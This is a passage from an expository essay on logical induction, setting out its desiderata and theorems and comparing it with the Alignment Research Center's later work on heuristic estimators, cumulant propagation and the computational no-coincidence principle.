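Vovk and colleagues also discuss the statistician Philip Dawid's version of the self-referential sentence, in which each event happens exactly if its forecast is below 50%. Their forecasts converge to 50%, and they point out that an observer who can measure the forecasts only with finite precision will find nothing wrong with them. Against gamblers whose bets can jump as the forecast changes, they think the forecaster would have to randomize, as a reflective oracle does. Fixed-point theorems are a standard tool for oracles too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses Kakutani's theorem, which is closely related to Brouwer's, to prove that reflective oracles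 exist.

Weighted sums of betting strategies are equally familiar, and Vovk and colleagues use them to combine several tests of a forecaster into one. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the idea of reading beliefs from market prices to Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who designed a learning algorithm around a prediction market in 2012. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own result as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language. They don't mention defensive forecasting in their survey of related work.

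The treatment of unsettled bets seems to be the part most specific to logical uncertainty. In the game that Vovk and colleagues study, each outcome arrives before the next forecast, so the gambler's capital is always a single known number, and a gambler who runs out is easy to stop. A trader in sentences may hold thousands of unsettled shares, so Budgeter has to keep the trader solvent in every plausible world, while new theorems gradually rule some of those worlds out.

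The choice of opponents matters as much. Denying a gambler any gains isn't enough to make the forecasts good, as Vovk and colleagues show with a gambler who tests only whether the forecasts are right on average. The forecaster can defeat this gambler by answering 1 whenever the events so far outnumber the sum of her forecasts, and 0 whenever they fall short. Even for a fair coin, the two totals never differ by more than 1, but every forecast is absurdly confident. Vovk and colleagues got sensible forecasts only after they added gamblers who bet when the forecast is close to a particular value. On a thousand simulated coin tosses, a simplified version of this method gave almost the same probabilities as a classical estimate based on the frequency of heads so far. TradingFirm goes much further by including every betting strategy that a polynomial-time program can write out, on any sentence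 of the language.

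## Which desiderata the criterion meets

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the seventeen desiderata: a program can compute the beliefs (item 1), and nobody can exploit them in practice (item 12). They then proved that formal versions of items 2 to 11 follow from the logical induction criterion, so every logical inductor has these properties. They see this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about mathematics is. Bayesian probability theory has similar support, since many sensible rules follow from the single requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner.

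| Desideratum | Outcome | In what sense |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computable approximability | Yes | A program computes each day's prices |
| 2. Coherence in the limit | Yes | The limiting prices obey Gaifman's conditions |
| 3. Approximate coherence | Eventually | Prices come to respect every linear relation between claims that a fast program can list |
| 4. Learning of statistical patterns | Eventually | On pseudorandom lists, prices converge to the frequency |
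| 5. Calibration | Eventually, with exceptions | Claims priced near p are true at a rate near p, if that rate converges |
| 6. Non-dogmatism | In the limit | Only theorems end at 1 and only refutable sentences at 0 |
| 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | In the limit | Every consistent theory with listable axioms keeps a positive probability |
| 8. Universal inductivity | In the limit | The limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure |
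| 9. Approximate Bayesianism | Yes | Conditional prices form a logical inductor too |
| 10. Introspection | Eventually | The reasoner's beliefs about her current prices become accurate |
| 11. Self-trust | Eventually | She defers to her later prices, except about paradoxes |
| 12. Approximate inexploitability | Yes | No polynomial-time trader exploits the prices |
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | No | Items 1 and 2 rule it out |
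| 14. Efficiency | No | The algorithm is far too slow to use |
| 15. Decision rationality | No | The algorithm doesn't choose what to think about |
| 16. Answers to counterpossible questions | Unclear | Conditional prices give answers only for a time |
| 17. Use of old evidence | Unclear | The answer depends on what counts as a theory |

### Believing theorems before their proofs

Suppose a program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. For each n, the claim "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running prg on n proves it. Suppose also that the run takes 2ⁿ days, so the result for n = 40 arrives after about three billion years. Because the claims are all theorems and a fast program can write them out, a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n converges to $1. From some day onward, the inductor gives the nth claim a probability above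 99% by day n, and the time between day n and the end of the run keeps growing.

If a polynomial-time program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to 1. This is a special case of the result about pseudorandom lists. Every sentence on a list of theorems is true, so the frequency of true sentences in any selection from it is 100%.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program that lists the claims to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs, and the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. Once enough of the formulas have held up, Hardy can reasonably believe the next one even if he can't prove it. Matching the nth claim with the nth day is arbitrary. The theorem applies separately to the list of odd-numbered claims and the list of even-numbered claims, so the reasoner also keeps up with two new claims a day, or with any number that grows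 polynomially.

Inductive coherence already implied this much, so the modified Demski prior could do it too. The criterion adds a great deal about relations between claims. Suppose exactly three of every seven claims on a list are true, but nobody can quickly tell which three. Her seven prices eventually add up to about $3, and they still do as new evidence changes the individual prices. The same applies to other linear equations and inequalities between truth values, as long as a fast program can list them.

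### Undecided sentences and the universal semimeasure

Non-dogmatism concerns the limiting prices. The price of an independent sentence can't converge to 0, because a trader could then buy an unlimited number of shares for a dollar in total. On any particular day, though, a logical inductor may price such a sentence at 0 without a disproof. This would violate Cromwell's law, but the price always recovers.

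The limit also has a minimum that depends on how simple the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ. There is a constant C above 0 such that, for every φ that the axioms do not refute,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

where P∞ is the limiting price. The December 2013 workshop had asked for a similar minimum based on the length of the sentence itself. Under this version, a sentence with a million symbols can have a fairly high minimum if a short program prints it.

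Universal inductivity requires a comparison with Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, M. M(σ) is the probability that a machine that can run any program, given one written by coin flips, produces output beginning with the bit string σ. If a 20-bit program prints a string, M of that string is at least about one in a million, the chance that the first 20 flips spell out that program. M is only a semimeasure because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions can add up to less than the probability of the string itself.

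To make a logical inductor predict observations, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that the axioms don't mention, and read bₖ as "the kth observation is a 1". Her probability for the string 011 is then the price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". The theorem is that, for some constant C above 0 and every string σ,

P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ).

This is what it means for her limiting prices to dominate the semimeasure. Suppose C is 1/1,000 and the observations alternate between 0 and 1 forever, a pattern that a 20-bit program can print. She then gives every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least about one in a billion. That probability is the product of the probabilities she gives to each observation, given the earlier ones. A product that stays above this level can contain at most 29 factors of 1/2 or less, so she gives the correct next observation a probability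 of 1/2 or less at most 29 times in the whole sequence.

The semimeasure M does not in turn dominate the logical inductor's limiting prices. If the bits encode which sentences are true, M gives probability 0 to the set of complete and consistent extensions of Peano Arithmetic. If that probability were positive, a machine supplied with coin flips would have a positive chance of writing out such an extension, which is impossible. A logical inductor gives the set a positive probability, by uniform non-dogmatism. M's zero probability also explains why one can't build a good reasoner about logic by conditioning M on one more axiom each day. The probability of the axioms goes to 0, and the conditional probabilities may then be poorly behaved.

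### Beliefs about present and future beliefs

Peano Arithmetic can describe any program, including the one that sets the prices, so its language contains sentences such as "On day n, the price of φₙ is between 60 and 70 cents." If the price is inside this range by more than a margin that shrinks to zero over time, the reasoner's price for the sentence on that same day approaches $1, and if it is outside the range by more than the margin, her price approaches $0. Traders can see the day's prices, so they would buy true claims about them if she sold those claims cheaply. The theorem needs a margin because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, and because a sentence may be about its own price, which may be at the edge of the range.

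A fast program can also write out a list of claims about her prices, so the result applies to them too. She comes to know what she believes, what she believes about that, and so on for any fixed number of steps. But the theorem is about lists, so it doesn't guarantee that on a given day she has already worked out how a particular sentence relates to her prices.

Self-trust involves what she expects her later prices to be. For any quantity X between 0 and 1, her expected value on day n is the average of her prices for "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". On day 4, for example, prices of $1, $1, $0.50 and $0 give an expected value of 0.625. This average always lies between 0 and 1, even if she hasn't yet learned that X has only one value.

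Her price for φₙ on day n then approaches the price she expects it to have on a later day, such as day 2ⁿ. Suppose φₙ is the claim that a remote digit of pi is a 7, and she expects to know the digit by day 2ⁿ. If her price today is 10 cents, she gives a 10% chance that the later price will be $1 and a 90% chance that it will be $0, which averages 10 cents. Once she has learned the pattern, she won't think a claim unlikely while expecting to find it likely later.

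A stronger theorem covers her conditional beliefs. Roughly, her probability for φ, given that she will later price it above 95 cents, is at least 95%, even if she thinks φ unlikely today. Without some qualification, this would be a mistake for a sentence such as "On day 2ⁿ, the reasoner's price for this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price will be 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so on that supposition she should give it a probability near 0.

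Garrabrant and colleagues therefore soften the supposition, so that a price slightly above the threshold counts as only partly above it. She gives the sentence a very low probability if she supposes that her later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 50% if she supposes only that it will be extremely close to 50 cents. She can thus trust her later self in general and still recognize a case where her later self will be wrong.

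### Calibration and conditional probabilities

Among the claims on a list that a logical inductor prices at about 80 cents, the proportion of true ones converges to about 80%, if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the need for this condition with an example much like the coins that EvOp had to predict. The list is divided into groups of one claim, ten, a hundred, and so on, and all the claims in a group are true if a certain remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. The inductor should price each claim at 50 cents. The tenth group contains a billion claims, and if they are all true, at least 90% of the claims priced so far are true, so the inductor's record looks terrible even though its prices were sensible.

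If the proportion doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to about 80%. The guarantee is stronger when a fast program selects the claims and she can find out whether each one is true before she has to price the next. In that case, the average difference between her prices and the truth goes to 0.

She can also calculate conditional probabilities by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ. Early on, this ratio may exceed 100%, in which case the definition caps it at 100%. For example, if on day 17 she prices "φ and ψ" at 12% and ψ at 1%, the ratio is 1,200%. The capped ratios still form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom, so one could start with a reasoner who knows only pure logic and condition her on Peano Arithmetic. This kind of conditioning is weaker than full Bayesianism, because her actual prices after a proof of ψ need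 not equal her earlier prices conditional on ψ.

### The consistency of arithmetic

The consistency of Peano Arithmetic shows what a reasoner without Gaifman inductivity can and can't believe. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor comes to believe by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer, as an inductively coherent reasoner does. If someone gives it a new method every day for finding a contradiction in arithmetic, it learns to expect each method to fail, however long the method would take to run.

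But the inductor never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general. That claim is independent, so non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price strictly between $0 and $1, though the criterion doesn't require the price to be high. Garrabrant and colleagues joke that an inductor asked about the general claim starts philosophizing about non-standard numbers, the extra objects in some structures that satisfy the axioms. The inductor also has to remain uncertain because otherwise one couldn't safely condition it on every further axiom that is consistent with the theory.

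A simpler reasoner could presume every theory consistent until someone derives a contradiction from it. This reasoner would also believe all the claims about proofs of limited length, but it would keep trusting an inconsistent theory until the contradiction turned up. By contrast, if a fast program lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor comes to believe by day n that the nth theory is inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found.

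Her beliefs about programs are similar. Suppose a program q runs forever, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it does. Then her price for "q halts" converges to a number above 0. But for any computable function f, her price on day n for "q halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0, because one can refute each of these statements by running q for f(n) steps. So she eventually expects q to run for more than f(n) steps, even if f(n) is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

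A reasoner that meets the criterion learns to expect programs to halt when every program on a list halts, and not to expect it when every program on the list provably runs forever. This doesn't solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If a list mixes the two kinds of program unpredictably, the reasoner may have no better guide than how often each kind appears.

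### Choosing what to think about

Each day, the algorithm runs every trader on its current list and sets prices for the sentences they trade. Nobody can direct it to work on one claim that matters for a decision, or stop it once the right decision is clear. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that it fails the desiderata of efficiency and decision rationality, and they describe it as purely inductive.

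In the discussion under Yuan's exposition, the mathematician Mike Shulman wondered whether the second failure is a defect of this algorithm or something more fundamental. He suggested that if no method could direct a reasoner to look for evidence about a particular claim, mathematical truth would be in some sense "nonlocal", with no way to tell in advance which statements bear on each other. He thought this would fit how distant fields of mathematics keep turning out to overlap. The criterion seems to leave the question open, because it restricts only the prices, not how to find them.

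Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, changed the framework to handle decisions directly. Their agent repeatedly faces a choice, picks an option, estimates her reward and then observes it. A hypothesis in this theory is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must not overestimate her rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she expects to get, she must test it again and again, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of what it promised.

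Such an agent can be built by auctioning off each decision. Hypotheses bid from their own limited wealth, and the winner pays its bid, makes the choice and collects the reward. A hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it collects therefore loses its wealth and influence. These agents learn to value a bet on a pseudorandom digit at its average payoff, much as logical inductors learn to price one. They don't have to assign a probability to every sentence of a language, and they need to observe only the results of choices they actually make. However, this theory also concerns long-run behavior.

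### Impossible suppositions and old evidence

Conditional prices suggest a way to answer counterpossible questions. To ask what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, one could condition the reasoner on its negation. As long as the negation has a positive price, she might give a high conditional price to "non-modular elliptic curves exist" and a low one to "1 + 1 = 3", which would be reasonable. Once the negation's price reaches 0, the ratio that defines a conditional price is undefined, and Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price of every sentence to 1 because this is convenient for their theorems. She then answers that everything follows, which the desideratum was meant to exclude.

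The theorem about conditioning is little help with counterpossible questions. If the axioms refute ψ, then eventually no plausible worlds remain in which ψ is true, and from then on traders cannot exploit bad prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the situation for counterpossible questions and old evidence interesting but unclear.

The philosopher David Corfield gave a mathematical example of old evidence in the discussion under Yuan's exposition. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure it is correct. A friend points out that when the height is 0, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but she didn't know that her formula gives it. If she had put a 10% chance on the formula being wrong and still giving the right area, her confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about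 83%.

Garber and Eells discussed this kind of solution, which needs a reasoner who can be unsure whether a formula gives a particular result. A logical inductor can be unsure of this. In her case, the new theory is a sentence, and its price can rise when she learns what the sentence implies.

One could instead compare scientific theories to traders, since traders also compete on the strength of their predictions. In that case, old evidence doesn't count, because shares in a well-established fact already cost about a dollar. A new trader that "predicts" the anomaly in Mercury's orbit makes no money from it. In the algorithm, a trader's initial influence depends only on its place in the list, and it can gain more only by anticipating something current prices don't yet reflect.

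### How long the long run can be

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge ample room for disagreement about desiderata that their algorithm meets only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. Two of their theorems show how serious these limitations are.

By the first, if two price histories differ on only finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does. For example, setting every price to 0 on day 23 doesn't change whether a history meets it. The reason is easiest to see when only finitely many prices on the altered days are above 0. A trader who exploits the altered prices can then store a table of them, make the same trades against the original prices, and end up within a fixed amount of the same net worth. So no finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion.

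The second theorem concerns how quickly she comes to believe theorems. Suppose a program f could take any sentence φ and any margin, and name a day after which her price for φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. We could then determine whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a whole number b and a day n, later than the day that f names for φ and the margin 1/b, on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

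If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1. If that limit is 97 cents and b = 50, for example, the second search succeeds when it reaches a late enough day on which the price is at most 98 cents, which it eventually will. One of the searches therefore always succeeds and gives the right answer. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory like Peano Arithmetic, so f can't exist.

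This argument uses only three facts about the reasoner: a program computes her beliefs, the probabilities she gives theorems approach 1, and those she gives other sentences do not. It therefore applies equally to the Demski prior and to the crude reasoner who waits for proofs, and gives no reason to prefer any of these rivals. Anyone who wants all three properties has to accept its conclusion.

The algorithm's bounds on traders' gains show roughly how many times a trader can profit from underpriced theorems. The calculation that limited the gain on the $5 account of the trader in position 10 to $98,304 limits the gain on its $1 account to $6,144. If that trader buys theorems at less than 99 cents and waits for each proof, it can do this at most about 614,000 times before such prices have to stop.

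Position 10 is very optimistic. If the firm lists programs by length, a typical 100-bit program is around position 2¹⁰⁰. The weights halve with each position, so its gains could reach about 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ dollars. Weights based on program length would reduce this to nearer 2¹⁰⁰ dollars. Neither figure limits the number of days, because the trader may have to wait a very long time for each proof.

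Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their work to Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No program can carry out that theory, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding accurate predictions and penalizing complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. They hope for a similar recipe for logical uncertainty, with experts who look for mistakes in the combined forecast, even about sentences they don't understand. They also expect that theorists can already use logical inductors in place of logically omniscient reasoners.

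The comparison with Solomonoff's predictor is accurate for the algorithm but somewhat overstates what the criterion guarantees. Solomonoff's predictor does as well as any computable rival to within a constant, from the first observation onward. The bounds on traders' gains give the algorithm a similar guarantee, even if the constants are enormous. The criterion by itself sets no such constant, as the first theorem shows. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that slower-running logical inductors may converge faster, and they leave open how much speed must be given up for a given gain in accuracy.

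### Whether it can recognize an analogy

Yuan was enthusiastic about the result in the month it came out, and hoped it might clarify the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians use. One such argument, by Boklan and Conway, supports the conjecture that no Fermat primes exist beyond those known. Corfield was less satisfied. He thought one of the most interesting questions in this area is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, and he expected the paper to help little with it. In his view, much of the answer lies in analogy. Leonhard Euler, for instance, treated sin(x)/x as if it were a polynomial and correctly found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares, long before any theory justified the step.

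Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor learns a certain kind of analogy. Suppose a fast program can list hard claims in each of two fields, and the nth claims on the two lists are usually both true or both false. The probabilities the inductor assigns to the two nth claims then converge, except where a difference between them makes its predictions more accurate. Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically", but doubted that many real analogies match up statements one for one, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

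Benson-Tilsen then argued more broadly that if mathematicians have some mental procedure for making creative leaps that turn out to be right, a polynomial-time program could presumably use the same procedure to trade. A logical inductor's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgments. This follows from the criterion if such a program exists. But a program with a mathematician's judgment would surely be much longer than 100 bits, so its weight in the algorithm would be correspondingly tiny.

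## The same procedure applied to heuristic arguments

Even if a program with a mathematician's judgment exists, a logical inductor would follow it only after the program's bets had paid off many times. Mathematicians often revise an estimate as soon as they read a good informal argument. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked for a program that does the same. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit that hopes to use such programs to estimate how often AI systems will fail in ways too rare for testing to reveal.

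The project started from properties that a good answer should have, as the work on logical uncertainty did. It is useful as a second case because one success can't show how reliable a method is. The two cases aren't fully independent, though, since Christiano contributed to both.

### Counting twin primes without a proof

Suppose we want the number of twin prime pairs, x and x + 2, with x up to a trillion. A random number in this range is prime with probability about 1 in 27.6. Nobody knows how to derive the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime. Under the presumption of independence, we multiply the probabilities of two events if we know of no relation between them. This gives a probability of about 1 in 763, or about 1.3 billion pairs.

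The estimate changes when someone notices a relation between x and x + 2. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Considering divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3, but if x is a prime above 3, x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance, so we multiply by 3/4. Continuing through the larger primes gives a total factor of about 1.32 and an estimate of 1.7 billion. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters in the long run. It appears to fit the data, but nobody has proved it.

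The same first step fails badly for x and x + 1. It again gives 1.3 billion prime pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The argument would also have given probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the risk that someone will notice a connection that overturns the estimate.

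### Six properties and two omissions

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and outputs an estimate. It doesn't search for arguments, just as a proof checker doesn't search for proofs. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

- **Constants:** its estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity:** its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
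- **Respect for proofs:** anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the program receives.
- **Irrelevance:** an irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
- **Order:** repeating or rearranging the arguments doesn't change it either.
- **Presumption of independence:** if no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates.

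They could state the properties about irrelevance and independence only informally, and they knew of no program that had all six.

Linearity alone rules out estimating a quantity by the midpoint of its proven bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyze. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule gives 1/2 for each and, by linearity, 2 for their total. But exactly one of the products is 1, so the total is 1. Treating A and B as independent and unbiased gives 1/4 for each product and the correct total of 1.

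Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse.

They also rejected the demand that every true sentence have a decisive argument, an argument that keeps the sentence's probability above 99% whatever arguments follow. Let G be the sentence "G has no decisive argument." If G had one, G would be false, so not-G would be true and would need a decisive argument too. Given both arguments, the program would have to assign more than 99% to both G and not-G, which would violate linearity. So G has no decisive argument, which makes G true.

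Christiano and colleagues claim this result even for a weaker requirement, under which someone can always answer the arguments against a true statement and bring its probability back near 1. Their proof of that version seems to have a gap, because a program that always adopts the conclusion of the longest argument meets the weaker requirement.

### Squares with negative averages

Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, estimates the average output of a formula that adds and multiplies random inputs. The inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The program works through the formula one operation at a time. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how the two factors vary together. A program that ignored covariances would estimate the average of an input's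 square as 0, when it is 1.

Covariances of later values can depend on how three earlier values vary together, and so on. Cumulants describe how two, three or more values vary together. There are too many to track, so an "argument" here is a list of the ones worth tracking. The program sets the others to 0, which is its presumption of independence.

According to Christiano and colleagues, this algorithm has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. The program isn't tracking the covariance of X and Z, so it uses 0. Its estimate of the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

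1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative.

In this case, it works well to guess that X and Z have covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the least committal value consistent with the other numbers. This raises the estimate to 0.42. But the same failure occurs with relations among more values, and Christiano and colleagues know of no repair for those cases that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing each negative estimate with 0 would discard information, and a simple version of that repair would break linearity.

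A further weakness resembles the one that Demski's troll exploits. The infinite sum of ±1/x^(2/3) for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on is almost certainly finite if the signs behave like coin flips, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone who calculates only positive terms for the program can therefore push its estimate as high as they like, and an opponent can then push it back down. Christiano and colleagues accept this for badly behaved quantities and hope that estimates of more ordinary ones will settle quickly.

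### Errors that the program could have predicted

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues added a principle to the list: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator should give 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. Once the estimator has proofs for all twenty digits, it should output the true value, 78.

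Now suppose the program, before it receives any proof, has to estimate what its answer will be after the proof about √101. It should again output 90. If it expected to output 91 later, it should have moved to 91 already. Christiano and colleagues call this property iterated estimation. Writing G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, they require

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π contains all the arguments in Π′. They also ask for error orthogonality, which roughly means that the program's errors should be uncorrelated, by its own reckoning, with any estimate it could make from the arguments it has. Otherwise it could improve its answer by adding some multiple of that other estimate.

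These properties are well motivated but may be too easy to satisfy. A program could recognize questions about its own later estimates and return its current ones. It would then satisfy iterated estimation without improving its estimates about digits or primes. The equations also refer to the program's own code, so they are of little use to someone still trying to find such a program.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the program's estimate of its errors with their average over a specified collection of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor if its error times the predictor averages 0. Suppose the problems are to evaluate 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent and average 0, and an estimator always answers 3b. Its error is 2a, which averages 0 and is independent of b, so the estimator is accurate with respect to b. But the error times a is 2a², which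 has a positive average unless a is always 0, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to a.

Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several predictors, always gives an estimator that is accurate with respect to all of them, but the weights can be hard to compute. Christiano and colleagues considered the average product of n related bell-curve variables, which equals a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. There are three terms for four variables and more than 654 million for twenty. Two predictors may each cover many of these terms compactly. Combining them by regression requires knowing how many terms they share, and Christiano and colleagues prove that finding this number can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which computer scientists don't expect any fast program to do.

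The theorem rules out a fast algorithm only for regression, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other accurate method is fast either. In another test problem, regression was feasible but sometimes gave negative estimates for quantities that had to be positive. A more natural estimator avoided this but wasn't accurate. They concluded that replacing the program's opinion with actual averages was unlikely to work, which left them without a satisfactory way to formalize an appealing principle.

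### From coherence to competing with samples

The Alignment Research Center's later work has aimed at narrower statements. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

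The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a string of the same length so that no two inputs share an output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. We should expect about a thousand such cases, so having none would be extraordinary. The conjecture is that some fast checker accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable hint, but rejects nearly all random circuits whatever the hint.

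The conjecture allows for ordinary luck. Hilton, a co-author of the 2024 paper, points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, around ten should occur for no special reason. He also says that the group would have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits turned out to have the property, which everyone expects them to lack. The conjecture remains unproved, but *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a weak form of it implies much stronger forms.

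By mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center's main goal was to compete with random sampling. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the "matching sampling principle", which holds that every type of computation has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances. "Mechanistic" roughly means never assuming that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones.

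Suppose we score each number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and want to estimate the average score. We check a thousand numbers and find that 600 score +1 and 400 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 200/1,000, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimator that treats the unchecked scores as unrelated and equally likely to be +1 or −1 gives 200/2³⁰, which is almost 0.

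The center reports that a form of cumulant propagation beats sampling at estimating the average output of neural networks with random weights. The method that failed in 2022 has succeeded at a different task, where small average error matters and an occasional impossible estimate can be acceptable. But the center still has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and no good explanation of how an estimator should use a hint about hidden structure, which was the purpose of arguments in the original proposal. The center writes of this second problem, in the same account, that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

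### The two efforts compared

| Step | Logical uncertainty, 2013–2016 | Heuristic arguments, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete test | The Benford test, with a known right answer | At first, a collection of convincing informal arguments; later, error compared with sampling |
| Impossibility theorems | Computability and limit coherence exclude Gaifman inductivity | None about the original six properties; limits on two stronger demands |
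| Single criterion that implies the rest | No efficient trader exploits the prices | None |
| Construction | An algorithm that provably meets the criterion | An algorithm for random neural networks, but none with all six properties |

The original test for heuristic estimators left much more to judgment than the Benford test does. Christiano and colleagues proposed collecting informal arguments that mathematicians find convincing, along with their conclusions. An estimator passes an example if someone can write a formal version of the argument that leads it to the right conclusion, and if no misleading arguments can then move its estimate far from that conclusion. They had no definition of a misleading argument, so they chose examples where any large revision would astonish experts. A programmer could hard-code the answers to a known list, so they planned to keep many examples secret. After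 sampling the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than three-quarters of the conjectures.

The theorem about Gaifman inductivity forced researchers to choose between particular desiderata. Nobody has shown that the six properties of an estimator conflict, and nobody could prove this for the full list while two of them remain informal. So when cumulant propagation produces a negative value for a square, it is unclear whether no algorithm can satisfy all six properties or whether nobody has found the right one yet.

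The closest counterpart to the logical induction criterion is the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because a trader who exploits a reasoner's prices has, in effect, found a predictable error in them. Garrabrant and colleagues derived a form of iterated estimation from their criterion, as part of self-trust, while Christiano and colleagues had to add it as a separate requirement.

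But a logical inductor may take as long as it needs to set prices against all its traders, and it can make mistakes for any finite length of time. A heuristic estimator has a harder task, because it has to combine its arguments quickly and give a sensible answer to the question at hand. The 2024 hardness theorem is about this quick combining step, so at least some of the difference in results probably comes from the problems themselves.

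## Which steps were method and which were luck

Luck may also explain part of the difference. The main evidence about the earlier search is Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, a dated list of events from June 2013 to 2016. He wrote it because people kept asking him how the result came about. He admits to good luck and to some foolish delays, which makes the history more useful than most accounts of successful research.

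The account is still one participant's memory of a success, written after he knew the outcome. He isn't sure which of his ideas he already had in June 2013, and he can't remember how much of his first proposal existed before he wrote it up a year later. A reader even seems to have corrected the date of the central discovery. Demski, Taylor, Soares and Critch don't seem to have published anything as detailed. Papers and posts from the time confirm several entries, but they can also mislead. For example, MIRI's April 2016 announcement still presented the two goals as uncombined, two months after Garrabrant had combined them.

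| Step | Date | Where it came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant meets Demski | By December 2013 | Chance | Memory only |
| They drop Garrabrant's first proposal | By August 2014 | Choice | Memory, plus a 2014 post with the proposal |
| The Benford test | After August 2014 | Choice | Good: papers from 2015 and 2016 |
| Garrabrant goes to work for MIRI | Spring 2015 | Chance | Memory only |
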